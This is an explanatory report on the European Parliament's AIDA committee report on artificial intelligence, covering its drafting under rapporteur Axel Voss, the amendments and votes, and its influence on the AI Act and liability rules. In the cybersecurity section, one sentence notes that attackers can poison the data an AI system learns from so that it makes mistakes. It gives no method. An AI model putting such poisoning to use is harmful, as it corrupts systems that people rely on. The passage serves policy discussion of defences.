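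Members acknowledged that this plan had a serious problem, because no current technique guaranteed full privacy. Experiments had shown that modern AI systems could re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. With a checklist, a company would know when it had met the legal standard, but someone might still be able to identify the people in its data.

Applying the rules uniformly would not have met Voss's objection either, because developers still could not reuse data freely even if every national authority interpreted purpose limitation in the same way. Research might help more, and members proposed funding machine learning methods that protect privacy. They also saw promise in synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones.

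### Platforms, voters and workers

Members were concerned about the power of companies as well as governments. Large online platforms control much of people's access to information, and they use AI to learn about users' identity, behaviour and past decisions. Political campaigns or foreign governments can use this data to send each voter a persuasive message without the voter noticing that they are being manipulated. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, worsen the problem because people may also start to doubt genuine videos. The committee's main proposal was to impose strong transparency obligations and enforce them effectively.

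AI might also help platforms limit hate speech and false news, but tests had shown that it understood context poorly. Platforms have a financial reason to leave up divisive posts, which may keep users engaged for longer. Members therefore wanted strong evidence that automated moderation works, and full respect for freedom of expression, before anyone relied on it.

On state surveillance, members warned that AI allows authorities to process information on an unprecedented scale. The law journal eucrim emphasised this point in *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI* (Pingen, 2022), which reported that members considered AI that monitors or spies on citizens incompatible with EU values. This is slightly too broad, because in paragraph 89 members applied that judgement to scoring citizens. They also condemned European companies for selling authoritarian governments biometric systems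 that would be illegal to use in the EU.

Members used some of their strongest language about the workplace. Voss had been "concerned" about AI surveillance of employees, but the committee condemned it as extremely abusive of workers' rights and wrote that employers should not be allowed to practise it. Employers often monitored staff without their knowledge, especially those working from home. Under the committee's proposals, employers would have to consult workers before introducing AI and be open about how it affected working conditions. Workers and their representatives could ask what data an employer collected and where it was stored. Humans would oversee the algorithms, and workers could challenge algorithmic decisions. Members also asked for legislation on AI at work.

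Members also asked the Commission to consider an initiative on "neurorights", which would protect people against AI-powered technology that could read or influence the brain. They asked it to seek the inclusion of these rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Police, cyberattacks and weapons

Voss had wanted police to use real-time facial recognition in "select locations" to prevent and investigate serious crimes, and he thought that carefully developed algorithms could be more neutral than human officers. The committee deleted both points. It still supported AI that helps police identify crime, but warned that misuse could lead to automated discrimination and leave people with few ways to seek redress. It therefore said that national governments should require meaningful human oversight and guarantee a remedy to anyone subject to an AI-based decision.

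Attackers can use AI to improve malware, and they can "poison" the data an AI system learns from so that it makes mistakes. AI in power grids, banks and hospitals also gives them new targets. Members proposed common cybersecurity requirements that would cover all product groups and apply throughout an AI product's life. They asked the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess the most sensitive sectors first, and encouraged governments to reward people who find vulnerabilities.

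In the draft, Voss wanted the EU to consider using AI for "cyber counter-strikes against repeat offenders", in close cooperation with NATO. The committee replaced this with a vaguer statement that AI-powered cyber defence works better with some offensive means, provided their use complies with international law.

Members thought that military AI could make weapons more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians and soldiers. But they also thought that governments might start wars more readily if they expected fewer casualties, and that automated systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict. They supported joint European research into military AI, subject to strict human control.

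In paragraph 292, members called for negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. For all other lethal AI weapons, a human would have to be responsible for choosing the target and deciding to attack. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and members argued that machines cannot make these judgements as humans do. The official draft did not call for a treaty, although Voss had warned that armed groups might soon turn cheap drones into autonomous weapons.

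Voss also wanted to exempt purely military and national security uses from civilian AI law, so that Europe would not fall behind adversaries with fewer rules. The committee wrote only that such uses should be "strictly distinct" from civilian ones, without specifying what law would govern them until countries agreed on a treaty.

### What the report left out

The final text does not explicitly call for a ban on remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance, for example through street cameras. Members did, however, remove Voss's endorsement of real-time facial recognition. They rejected social scoring in principle and did not want public money to support it, but they did not explicitly ask for a law against it. They also proposed no penalties for companies that break the AI rules.

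The report also has no rules for general-purpose AI models. The nearest term, "general AI", appears only in the passage on hypothetical fears. This is a significant gap in a system that classifies AI by its use, because other companies can build one model into a homework assistant, a recruitment tool and a medical product. Members did not specify whether the model's developer would have to assess all these uses in advance, or whether each company would assess its own product, perhaps without knowing how the model had been trained.

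## How did Parliament adopt the report, and did it shape the AI Act?

Voss presented his draft to AIDA on 9 November 2021, warning that European values and companies would be sidelined unless the EU acted, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*. The EPP held only nine of the committee's seats, so he needed votes from groups that disliked much of the draft. He got them four and a half months later, one day before the committee's mandate ended.

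### Two drafts and 1,384 amendments

The European Parliament published Voss's official draft, which had to fit a character limit and ran to 37 pages. Voss put the complete 55-page version on his own website, with the missing passages highlighted in yellow. In the official draft, he promised to table those passages as amendments on 6 December. This let the other groups see early what he wanted, but it also added to the amendments he would have to negotiate as rapporteur.

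Members tabled 1,384 amendments, more than eight for each of the official draft's 165 paragraphs. Some were minor, such as the first, which the Left tabled and which appears in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1-281 Projet de rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle à l'ère du numérique* (2021). It added Article 16 of the EU treaty, on the protection of personal data, to the legal provisions listed at the top, and the final report cites that article. Other amendments dealt with who should hold power. In the European Parliament's *Amendments 826-1108 Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), five S&D members sought to change the paragraph on supervising AI laws, where Voss had proposed his AI Board, and the final report does not include the board.

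Because a committee cannot sensibly vote on that many amendments one at a time, the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other groups, write compromise amendments that each replace several rival proposals. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, was Renew's shadow rapporteur. In the February debate, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, spoke for the S&D, Geert Bourgeois for the ECR and Pernando Barrena for the Left. According to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), members adopted every compromise amendment, and the amendments these covered then lapsed. The final text has 304 paragraphs.

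### What the groups settled

By February 2022 the arguments had become repetitive. "It is always the same issues", Voss complained, according to Agence Europe, listing data protection, data generated by AI, geopolitics, and whether to mention China by name. Ansip wanted the report to say nothing about law enforcement, because Parliament would have to debate it later. Bourgeois warned against burdening small companies. Barrena thought the text still lacked safeguards for democracy.

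The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that members from the left to the centre insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the GDPR, and that the negotiators instead used wording in line with the EU's existing data strategy. The Green MEP Damian Boeselager was pleased with the language on access to data for researchers and small firms. He also wanted to stop concentration in the data economy from spreading to AI, and the report's conclusion contains a warning about this.

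The published report still names China, mostly when comparing national strategies, but no longer presents it as the main culprit. Voss's introduction had described digital tools as instruments of manipulation used by "authoritarian states and their proxies". The published version attributes the manipulation to "some corporate actors" as well as autocratic governments. The committee also changed the conclusion, where Voss had written that the benefits of AI should guide regulation and public communication, to say that both the benefits and the risks should.

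The negotiators left out facial recognition because it was too difficult. According to Bertuzzi, Voss got his text through on the risk-based approach, sandboxes and the use of AI by police. The first two were not hard to win because they were already in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. On policing, Voss kept little more than general support for using AI against crime.

### The votes

AIDA adopted the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Nine EPP members voted in favour, along with six from the S&D, five from Renew, three Greens and two unaffiliated members. Both members of the Left voted against, and the three ECR and three ID members abstained. The Left and the ECR seem to have had opposite reasons for not supporting the report, since in the February debate Barrena of the Left had asked for higher standards and Bourgeois of the ECR for lighter rules.

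Parliament adopted the report in plenary on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. About 78% of those voting supported it, compared with 76% in committee. In the debate, Voss warned that Europeans would resign themselves to "the status of digital colonies" if they lost the lead, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). His colleagues had deleted that phrase from his report.

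Ansip gave more practical reasons. In a statement published by the ALDE Party (2022), the European party to which many Renew members belong, he praised the report's urgency and said the EU had to increase its investment in AI significantly. IEU Monitoring reported that after the committee vote he had called the text "a good vision paper", which is a fair description because the resolution is not binding. Renew Europe's *European Parliament endorses roadmap to make the EU an artificial intelligence leader* (2022) credits the report with a plan for an EU Cyber Defence Agency, but the roadmap's section on cyber defence calls only for stronger capabilities within the existing European Defence Agency.

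### Criticism and replies

Most of the criticism of the report came from inside Parliament and concerned the November draft. The progressive groups objected to the draft's whole narrative, in which Europe was inevitably losing an international competition. Voss replied that the danger was real and that Europe had to stay competitive. In a partial concession, members removed much of the fatalism from the draft but kept his emphasis on the benefits of AI and his finding that Europe was behind.

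Colleagues also accused Voss of trying to link the report to the AI Act. Such a link would have helped him, because members would find it awkward to contradict a position they had adopted only a year earlier. Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that nobody should exaggerate the connection, since own-initiative reports only send a political message and the negotiations on the law would be much tougher.

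Little criticism of the final report appeared in print. Campaigners had more reason to focus on the AI Act, which, unlike the report, would create enforceable rights and duties. At a Euractiv event the week before the committee vote, Laure Baudrihaye-Gérard of the legal charity Fair Trials rejected the idea that technology is neutral and said that AI replicates discrimination. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that once someone builds the infrastructure for remote biometric identification, nobody will be able to stop it. Both were talking more about AI in practice than about AIDA. The final report addresses Baudrihaye-Gérard's concern through human oversight and a right to redress, but it does not address Wiewiórowski's warning.

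Some critics thought the AI Act was too weak, and others thought it was too strict. Benifei objected that the Commission's proposal lacked a crucial safeguard, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone uses a high-risk system, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. AIDA had only asked the EU to "consider" mandatory human rights checks on developers. The final law requires the assessment, but mainly from public bodies and companies that provide public services. In June 2023, executives of more than 150 European companies wrote that Parliament's version would damage competitiveness. Tudorache replied that they could not have read the text carefully.

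### Who would handle the AI Act?

The AI Act affects consumer products, policing, civil rights, industry and liability, and each of these belongs to a different standing committee. The internal market committee (IMCO) initially had the lead, with Benifei as rapporteur, but other committees, including civil liberties (LIBE) and legal affairs, wanted a larger role. The dispute lasted until December 2021, when the group leaders gave IMCO and LIBE joint responsibility. Tudorache became LIBE's rapporteur alongside Benifei, and legal affairs and several other committees wrote opinions.

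IMCO and LIBE held their first joint exchange on the AI Act on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission published its proposal. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Committee Urges Member States to Design a Roadmap for AI* calls this exchange the start of parliamentary work on the Act. In paragraph 126 of its report, AIDA asked Parliament, the Commission and the Council to handle internal "competence conflicts" better because they can cause this kind of delay in legislation.

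In paragraph 158 of the draft, Voss had gone further and called for a digital committee with legislative powers, so that a single committee would handle laws like the AI Act. He also listed which parts of the roadmap each existing committee should carry out in the meantime. AIDA dropped both ideas and asked "relevant committees" in general to follow up. The omission of the digital committee is unsurprising, because it would have taken work from the standing committees on which AIDA's own members sat.

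### The people who carried on

AIDA could not amend the AI Act, but many of its members did so through their other committees. Benifei and Tudorache voted for the AIDA report and then led the work on the law. Eva Maydell wrote the industry committee's opinion on the Act, and Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) wrote the environment committee's. Svenja Hahn (Renew) and Kim van Sparrentak (Greens) negotiated as shadow rapporteurs.

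Voss wrote the opinion of the legal affairs committee, which adopted it on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022), the opinion contained exceptions for research and for AI sold between businesses. AIDA had refused him the business exception six months earlier. The final law exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but not business-to-business AI. Voss evidently did not regard the AIDA text as settling these points, which is a reason to doubt that it settled much for others.

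### Testing the claim of influence

In a brochure that the EPP Group (2024) published on 13 May 2024, less than a month before the European elections, Voss and Maydell claimed that the AIDA roadmap "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI". The brochure was campaign material, and a similar idea in two texts does not prove that one came from the other. The Commission's proposal appeared a year before the AIDA report, so anything already in the proposal cannot have come from the report.

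The plenary adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's 351-page *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), which IMCO and LIBE members used in May, shows how extensive the negotiations were. Parliament and the Council then agreed on the final law, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages.

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | AIDA report, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
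|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software made with techniques on a list | Take inspiration from the OECD | Close to the OECD definition, no list | Close to the OECD's revised definition |
| Sandboxes | Countries may set them up | Supports them | At least one in each country | At least one in each country, alone or jointly |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Ban for police, with exceptions | No clear position | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |
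| General-purpose AI models | No specific rules | No rules | Duties for developers of "foundation models" | Duties for developers, with more for models that pose systemic risk |
| Governance | Board of national authorities | Consistent enforcement, no named body | Independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission, plus a board of national representatives |

The definition of AI is the strongest evidence that AIDA influenced the Act. In paragraph 132 members recommended using the concepts of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, because a shared definition would help the EU shape international rules. In 2023 Parliament moved the Act's definition closer to the OECD's. Maydell argued for the OECD definition in AIDA and again in the industry committee, so the report could plausibly have influenced the law. But the Commission's proposal already borrowed some of the OECD's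 language, and members also had legal reasons to want a narrower definition. Voss, for example, wanted to leave out certain static algorithms. AIDA probably helped build support for the OECD definition without being the source of it.

The report mostly agreed with the Commission on sandboxes. EPP Group authors cite their "ambitious approach" to sandboxes as an achievement, but the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already had a chapter on them. Parliament's main change was to require every country to provide one, which paragraph 129 of the AIDA report does not demand. The EPP also takes credit for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, which the Commission had already proposed.

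On biometric identification, Parliament followed an earlier resolution of its own much more closely than the AIDA report. It adopted that resolution, on AI in criminal law, on 6 October 2021, while Voss was still drafting the report. The resolution called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and for a moratorium on most facial recognition by police. The AIDA report cited the resolution in its preamble but otherwise avoided the subject. In June 2023 the plenary backed tighter limits than the Commission had proposed and rejected an EPP attempt to restore some exceptions for police. National governments then insisted on exceptions, and the final law looks more like the Commission's proposal than anything Parliament had asked for.

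The rules on general-purpose AI models came from later events. National governments had begun discussing such systems in the Council in late 2021, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the committee had ceased to exist, made the question urgent. In the foreword to the EPP brochure, the group's chairman Manfred Weber nonetheless wrote that AIDA's members had been making sure that guardrails would be in place for systems "such as ChatGPT".

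The report also had little influence on the AI Act's governance structure. Voss's draft was closer to the board proposed by the Commission than AIDA's adopted text was. Parliament's proposal for an independent AI Office went well beyond both, but the office that now supervises general-purpose models is part of the Commission.

Of these five subjects, AIDA may have influenced one and supported another that was already under way. It probably affected people more than the text. Members who later negotiated the law had spent eighteen months listening to the same experts and arguing with each other, in discussions led by Tudorache. That could have made the later talks easier, although the votes are not evidence of how those talks would have gone without AIDA.

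### Liability and the Digital Omnibus

The report had less influence on liability, the subject Voss knew best. In paragraph 143, members looked forward to the Commission's proposal on AI liability, and they wanted strict liability for high-risk systems. The directive the Commission proposed in September 2022 did not include strict liability. It would have made it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU did revise its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, as members had proposed in paragraph 145. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised rules into effect.

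In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems applied, the Commission proposed revising the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Commission wanted to tie the start date to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, had been a substitute member of AIDA.

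Voss and Maydell had anticipated this problem. In the 2024 brochure, they insisted that standards and guidelines should be ready before the Act took effect, so that companies would know what to do. Members of AIDA had also asked the Commission to order standards faster. The standards were still late, so the Omnibus moved the deadlines.

Parliament gave the changes to the same two committees that had handled the Act. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the rapporteurs Michael McNamara (Renew) and Arba Kokalari (EPP) included in their draft only what they could agree on and left other groups to propose the rest. Tudorache had left Parliament in 2024. Voss had moved on to copyright and generative AI, and drafted another own-initiative report on that subject in 2025. A group of S&D members including Benifei proposed the first of the 370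 amendments in the European Parliament's *Amendments 1-370 Draft report Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025).
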